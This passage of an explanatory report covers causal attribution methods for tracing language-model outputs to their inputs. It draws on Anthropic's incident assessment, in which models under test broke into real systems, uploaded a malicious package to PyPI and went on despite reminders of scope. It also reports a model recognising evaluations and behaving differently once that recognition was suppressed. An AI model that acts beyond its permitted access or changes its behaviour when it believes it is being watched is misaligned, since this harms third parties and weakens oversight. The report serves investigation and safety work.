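The two approaches can also be combined. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP and Integrated Gradients to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of to words. It changes a single sentiment word in a sentence so that the right answer is known. The scores identified the effects on the features better than chance when the edit inserted a word, but not when it removed one.

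### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the huge number of comparisons it made, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that a deeper problem underlies it.

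The paper collects cases in which a method finds a plausible explanation in a network with random weights. Attribution maps for images can still look sensible after the classifier's weights have been randomised. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. Methods that intervene on the model have also succeeded on random networks, including circuit searches and tests of whether a network matches a high-level algorithm.

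The proposed control is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network. Let $T$ measure how well the explanation fits the real model and $T_b$ how well it fits random copy $b$, for $B$ copies. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random copies fits as well, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, $p$ is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the finding could easily be an artefact. Twenty copies are enough for $p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, provided none of them fits as well.

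The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on BERT told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance at every layer. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random versions only at the middle layers. Probes on random networks probably do well because these networks still preserve information about which words are in the text, and the words alone reveal a good deal about sentiment and part of speech.

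For input attribution, a failed control rules out the claim that the scores reflect something the model learned, but the scores can still be correct. The paper suggests using the correlation between scores and the measured effects of interventions as $T$. Leave-one-out scores are the measured effects of deleting single tokens, so for that intervention the correlation is 1 on the trained model and on every random copy, and $p$ is 1. The scores are nevertheless correct, because a random network also depends on its input, and a method can describe that dependence accurately.

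Full randomisation is only one of the controls the paper recommends. Researchers can also reset a single block of the network, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version, depending on which alternative explanation they want to exclude. They should report how much the result varies with the data and settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds checks with control behaviours, which test whether a component matters specifically for the behaviour being studied or for everything the model does.

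### Several explanations for the same output

The deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Random controls don't solve it.

The paper's example can be adapted to the red light. Let $X$ be 1 if the statement mentions a red light and 0 if not. Two heads, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the model writes "red" if at least one head outputs 1. A researcher looks for the circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuits with only $A$, only $B$, and both heads all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are interchangeable.

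A different intervention shows which circuit is right. It forces $A$ to 1 on a statement without a red light, the value $A$ would have if there were one. The real model then writes "red". The circuit with only $B$ predicts that it won't, because it doesn't include $A$. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both heads.

The best reply for defenders of causal methods is that researchers can set any internal value in a language model and rerun it as often as they like, which they can't do with a brain, and that each additional kind of intervention can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, but points out that in the example we already know which interventions to try. In a large model, backup routes may become active only in certain contexts, and finding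 the interventions that separate them is an open problem. A high score for one explanation doesn't rule out an incompatible one with an equally high score, whether the explanation is a circuit in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark or an attribution graph that has passed its intervention tests.

Some researchers reply that a network implements one particular algorithm, even if the evidence fits several. That may be true, but they still need evidence to identify which one. Others hope that better methods will remove the failures. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are already statistical.

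The ambiguity is sometimes harmless for an operator who only wants to trace an output to its input. If both heads copy the same mention of the red light, all three circuits lead back to it, and the operator doesn't need to know which circuit is right. If $A$ copies the early mention and $B$ the late one, the circuits point to different sentences. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits in such cases, which here means telling the operator that either sentence may be enough.

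## Which operator questions can be answered now

Many operator questions are about whether the output would have been different if part of the input had been different. Anyone who can run the model can answer them by changing that part and running the model again. For example, an operator who learns that either of two sentences may be enough to cause an error can edit both and check whether the error goes away. Examining the model's internals helps when the question is about the computation itself, or when there are too many possible changes to try.

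### From a faulty summary to its cause

Suppose the witness statement has 2,000 tokens in 40 sentences, and the summary wrongly says that the second car ran a red light. The operator first has the model write 100 summaries of the unchanged statement to see how often the error appears. Suppose 30 of them contain it. If only one did, measuring what affects the error would take thousands of runs.

Next, the operator keeps the faulty summary fixed and scores each sentence of the statement by leave-one-out ablation. This takes 40 runs, plus one for the full statement. The method misses a red light that the statement mentions twice, so the operator also deletes random groups of sentences, as ContextCite does.

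The scores only produce suspects, since deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the ones around it. To confirm a suspect, the operator edits it so that the text still reads normally. They change "waiting at a red light" to "waiting at the stop line" in both places and have the model write 100 new summaries. If 4 of these contain the error, the rate has fallen by 26 percentage points, with a standard error of

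$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

so the true fall is probably between 16 and 36 points. The operator should also reword an unrelated sentence as a control. If that lowers the error rate just as much, the summary is sensitive to any edit and the red light has no special role.

By now the operator knows that the mentions of the red light cause most of these errors, and has a wording that avoids them. They would need to look inside the model only if the mechanism mattered, for example to find out whether the model tends to attach a detail about one car to another, which could also affect statements without traffic lights. Similarly, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones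 only when those fail, an approach it calls "method minimalism".

### How the cost grows with length

Deleting passages one at a time takes much more compute for longer documents, because there are more passages to delete and each run is longer. If a document is ten times as long, the model must process a hundred times as many tokens. The table assumes 50-token passages and counts only input tokens.

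| Document | One passage at a time | Random groups | Search by halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 40 runs, 80,000 tokens | 32 runs, 32,000 tokens | 12 runs, 24,000 tokens |
| 20,000 tokens | 400 runs, 8 million tokens | 52 runs, 520,000 tokens | 18 runs, 360,000 tokens |
| 200,000 tokens | 4,000 runs, 800 million tokens | 72 runs, 7.2 million tokens | 24 runs, 4.8 million tokens |

The table's estimate for random groups is based on three assumptions: 32 runs are enough for 40 passages, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, and each run keeps half of the text. A search by halves deletes each half of the document in turn, then does the same within the half that matters more, until one passage is left. The table counts every run of this search at full length, which slightly overstates the compute needed.

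The search by halves takes the least compute, but it can't narrow down the input when the two mentions of the red light are in different halves, because deleting either half leaves the output unchanged.

Confirmation takes 200 runs of the full document, 100 with the original passage and 100 with the edited one. That is 400,000 input tokens for the shortest document and 40 million for the longest. For short documents, this sampling therefore takes more computation than scoring. Software that stores the computation for a prompt's unchanged opening can save roughly half the work when the deleted passages are spread evenly through the text.

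### Five questions and their tests

The table lists five common questions, each restated in a form that an operator can test. The run counts are rough estimates, and only the count in the last row includes the search for suspects.

| Question | Form that a test can answer | Access | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer come from the document or from memory? | Does the answer change when the document states something else? | API | About 200 |
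| What set off a refusal or an odd action? | Does the action become rarer when this passage changes? | API | About 200 per passage |
| Did a personal attribute affect the decision? | Do decisions differ between files that differ only in this attribute? | API | About 800 for a 10-point difference, 3,100 for 5 points |
| Which earlier step led to the agent's action? | Does the action become rarer when the run restarts from an altered version of this step? | Full record of the run, the same model, and its tools or a simulation of them | About 200 continuations per step |
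| What can an API alone reveal? | How does the output change when each part of the prompt changes? | API, preferably with token probabilities | One per part, then about 200 to confirm |

All of these tests can be run through an API, an interface for sending text to a model and receiving its output without access to the weights. Some of them need fewer runs on an open model, because a single run gives the exact probability of an output, which the operator would otherwise have to estimate from many samples.

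### Document or memory

Deleting a document is a poor test of whether the model used it if the model also learned the relevant fact in training. If a report says that a company began trading in 1998 and the model learned the same year in training, it will still answer "1998" from memory after the report is deleted. The unchanged answer doesn't show that the model made no use of the report when it was present.

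Changing the fact is more informative. The operator replaces 1998 with 1987 wherever it occurs and asks again. If the model now answers "1987" in 95 of 100 runs, the document controls the answer. If it still answers "1998", the operator removes the document and asks the question alone. If the answer is "1998" even then, it must come from the model's training or from something in the question. It is easy to overlook the question as a source, as with the football club whose name contains "Newport".

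A result that the answer follows the document is highly trustworthy. A result of "memory" is less certain, because the operator reaches it by ruling out only the other sources they thought of. The test also doesn't show which source the model used for the original report, where the document and the model's memory agreed. Answering that requires examining the model's internals. *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* (Jin and Harrasse, 2026) presents a research agenda that includes this competition between known facts and conflicting statements in the prompt. The token scores that Sun and colleagues tested were only a weak guide to the source, so for a single answer the edit is better evidence.

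### The passage behind an action

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) is the most detailed public example of tracing a model's unwanted actions to their context. It examines four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

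Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real. To find out what would have stopped it, the investigators edited the record of the run shortly before the attack, had the model continue from there many times, and used a language model to classify each continuation.

| Change to the record | Only read from the real system | Went further | Total |
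|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Went further" means that the model changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its login. The results suggest that the model's choice depended on whether it had permission, but not on further proof that the situation was real. Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed this, because it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the repeated runs.

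The second result is less certain than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per version. If so, the registration record could have lowered the rate by up to about 21 points without the experiment reliably detecting it. The banner's effect is much clearer, at 28 points or more.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation. The investigators added evidence that the connection was real when the model was about to commit to this plan. The share of continuations that said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. An operator who measured only what the model wrote would have concluded that the evidence made a large difference.

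The original plan did stop completely when one added line told the model that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account from August, reports that the initial set-up also contributed. Telling the models that there was no internet may have led them to doubt that what they found was real. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

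An operator can investigate a refusal in the same way. They delete or reword one passage at a time and record how often the model refuses, or how likely it is to begin with the refusal's opening words. Reading some of the new answers also helps, because an edit can turn an outright refusal into an evasive reply that a count of refusals would miss.

### Earlier steps in a long agent run

Long runs make this harder. The record of Claude Mythos 5's run has almost 1,900 actions. Continuing the run 100 times from each action would take about 190,000 continuations, and many would have to last several turns to show what the model did next. Anthropic instead read the record for turning points and focused on a few, including actions 58 and 67.

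The investigators suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. They tested this by adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came last in the record, the model stopped in 90% of the continuations. That fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

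Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. The model's own recent actions seem to matter, but they also push the reminder further back in the text. Replacing those actions with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the decline comes from distance alone.

Another incident involved an unreleased research model. It broke into a stranger's system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Resampling showed how unusual this was, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the continuations from that point. The investigators tried several changes:

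| Change at the point where the model stopped | Stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the company is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral control statement suggests that writing any opening for the model's reasoning affected its behaviour somewhat, but far less than stating that the company was real. If the 5.5% chance of stopping applied independently to every ten actions, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But if the runs that continue past this point would never stop, waiting longer would not help. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

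The lack of an option to quit also contributed to the model's behavior. When the investigators changed the instructions so that it could end an impossible task without a penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. When they restarted it later, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of the runs. The same instruction was therefore less effective at the later step, though what the model had recently been doing also differed between the two tests.

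Some influences come from the whole history rather than from any one step. The investigators showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool output from its run, without the surrounding record, and asked whether the output came from a real system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. Part of the gap arises because the copies were asked directly, while nobody had asked the model during the run. But the model had described 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation, so its earlier context evidently changed how it read them.

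These experiments have limits that an operator would also face. They begin partway through a run, so the record already contains bad behaviour that the model may continue. In the longer continuations, another Claude model imitated the tools' responses, perhaps imperfectly. The investigators also used language models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand. They have most confidence in comparisons between versions, where classification errors are more likely to cancel out.

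The interpretability tools contributed less. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, natural language autoencoder explanations indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this and its other readings of activations inconclusive, but they are relevant to whether the model had unspoken doubts, which editing the record can't settle.

In July, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning to report that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from that evidence alone.

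An operator who already knows which action went wrong has a much smaller task than one who must search for incidents. Sampling 100 continuations for each of three versions of two steps would take 600 continuations in total. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could carry out an investigation on that article's scale. This is true of the search for incidents, in which automated reviewers read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

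### Personal attributes

If a model rejects a job application, the operator may want to know whether the applicant's name affected the decision. They create two copies of the application that differ only in the name, run each many times and compare the rejection rates. The number of runs for each copy is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rejection rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. For rates of 60% and 50%, it comes to about 385 runs per copy. For 55% and 50%, it is about 1,560.

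The test is trustworthy for the names and applications it covers. But a name can suggest ethnicity, sex, age and social class at once, so the operator needs several names of each kind to separate their effects. Other details, such as an address or a school, can suggest the same attributes and still influence the decision after the name has changed. A result from one application is also weak evidence about others, so a test of a hiring system needs varied applications.

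Even a precise difference in rejection rates doesn't show whether the name decided a particular case. Suppose the model rejects 60 of 100 copies with the first name and 50 of 100 with the second. Now suppose we pair the runs so that each pair has the same random choices and differs only in the name. Between 10 and 50 of the 60 rejections could have been acceptances with the second name, depending on how the rejections overlap. The chance that the name decided a particular one of those 60 rejections could therefore be anywhere from one sixth to five sixths.

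If the model always gives the same decision for the same text, swapping the name once shows whether the name made the difference for that exact application. The operator should also try harmless rewordings, because almost any edit may change a borderline decision. Asking the model or reading its reasoning is a poor substitute, since reasoning models almost never mentioned such biases in the tests by Macar and colleagues.

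### What an API can reveal

Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* presents PIZZA, a free tool that scores how much the words of a prompt affect the answer, which operators can use without access to the model's weights. PIZZA deletes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures how the answer's probability or meaning changes. It measures changes in meaning by comparing embeddings of the original and new answers.

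In the example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John then enters the room. The prompt asks what John thinks is in the box and requests a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. The scores for "Answer in 1 word" ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, while each piece of the label scored 0.09. When the developers changed that instruction, the model answered correctly.

The scores alone would not have pointed to the instruction as clearly. The developers say the instruction scored higher than the contents of the box, but "apple" had the highest score, at 0.36. Their evidence is that the model answered correctly after the edit. A single correct answer could be chance, so a careful operator would run both versions many times.

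PIZZA has no access to a closed model's tokeniser, so it uses GPT-2's instead. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it needs about $n$ runs to test each token, or $0.75n$ to test each word. A hierarchical version starts with large overlapping chunks and splits only those that matter. This can take far fewer runs when a few words account for the answer, but the developers estimate it could take $4n$ or more in the worst case. Like the search by halves, the hierarchical version can discard a fact that occurs in two places.

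An operator with only an API can therefore answer the first three questions in the table, and the fourth if the provider lets them submit an edited history. They can't tell which of two interchangeable mentions the model copied, or whether it detected a problem that its output left out. They should also record the model version and settings, because the provider can change the model before the investigation, and a test of the new version would not explain the old output.

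### Banks and models built for attribution

Regulators expect banks to validate the models they use, so banks are particularly interested in these methods. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, propose mechanistic interpretability for language models in finance, for uses including compliance, trading and investment advice. They use sparse autoencoders to examine models. Earlier research applied mechanistic methods to GPT-2 small on simple tasks designed for compliance monitoring.

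The Barclays team says that financial firms mostly use closed models from vendors and validate them by their behaviour. The team wants to move to open-weight models so that it can also examine their internal features. In October 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduced a podcast about Shater and Tatsat's method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The continued work shows serious interest from a large bank. To rely on such a monitor, though, a bank would have to measure how often the monitor misses a bad decision and how often it raises a false alarm, and compare the results with those of simpler checks on the text.

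Guide Labs designs its models for attribution from the start. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claims that its model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and claims that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on this diffusion model.

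Deletion is a fairer test of this model than of most because the model was trained on masked text. The company also claims, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, that the model's representations match human concepts better as the model gets larger. An operator could use the attributions to find a suspect concept or passage, then suppress it and check whether the output changes.

A forum discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, questions whether the concepts really cause the outputs. Its author believes the model passes its final internal state through a sparse autoencoder whose features were matched to labelled concepts during training, and argues that training a model to look interpretable could produce convincing labels that don't reflect how the model produces its outputs. If the output does pass through these features, they must affect it, so the more pressing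 concern is whether each feature represents only what its label states. One test would be to suppress a concept and check for unrelated changes.

Guide Labs also offers Clarity, a platform based on an instruction-following version of Steerling-8B. The company says Clarity shows the concepts behind an output and traces the output to training data. According to Guide Labs, the free software release includes examples for attribution to concepts and input features, but doesn't directly support attribution to training data. These tools work only on Guide Labs' own model, so they don't help an operator whose error came from another model.

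### Two laboratories change their aims

Two leading interpretability teams have changed direction, partly because simple tests are useful. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress by their results on those problems.

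Nanda and colleagues' reasons come partly from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they reproduced activations with few active features. They now think this measure taught them little about whether the features were useful. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. They were more helpful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

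They contrast this with a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did this without a full account of the model. Nanda described the case as influential in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement.

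Nanda has also become more pessimistic about the original goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team explained its own change a year later, in December 2026. Lindsey's more urgent reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision. Operators may therefore find a model's written reasoning less useful just as tools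 for reading its activations receive more attention.

One commenter on the DeepMind announcement disputes the case for short-term work, arguing that the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic work has to compete with simple methods on tasks that suit those methods, so the research that survives is whatever improves the results, whether or not it adds to understanding.

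The limits of the operator's own tests are another argument for full reverse-engineering. Editing the witness statement shows how the model handles the edited versions, but no number of edits can cover every statement it may receive. With a complete account of the mechanism, the operator could predict which other inputs would lead to the same error. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more time and investment could make such an account possible, and they don't ask others to stop trying.
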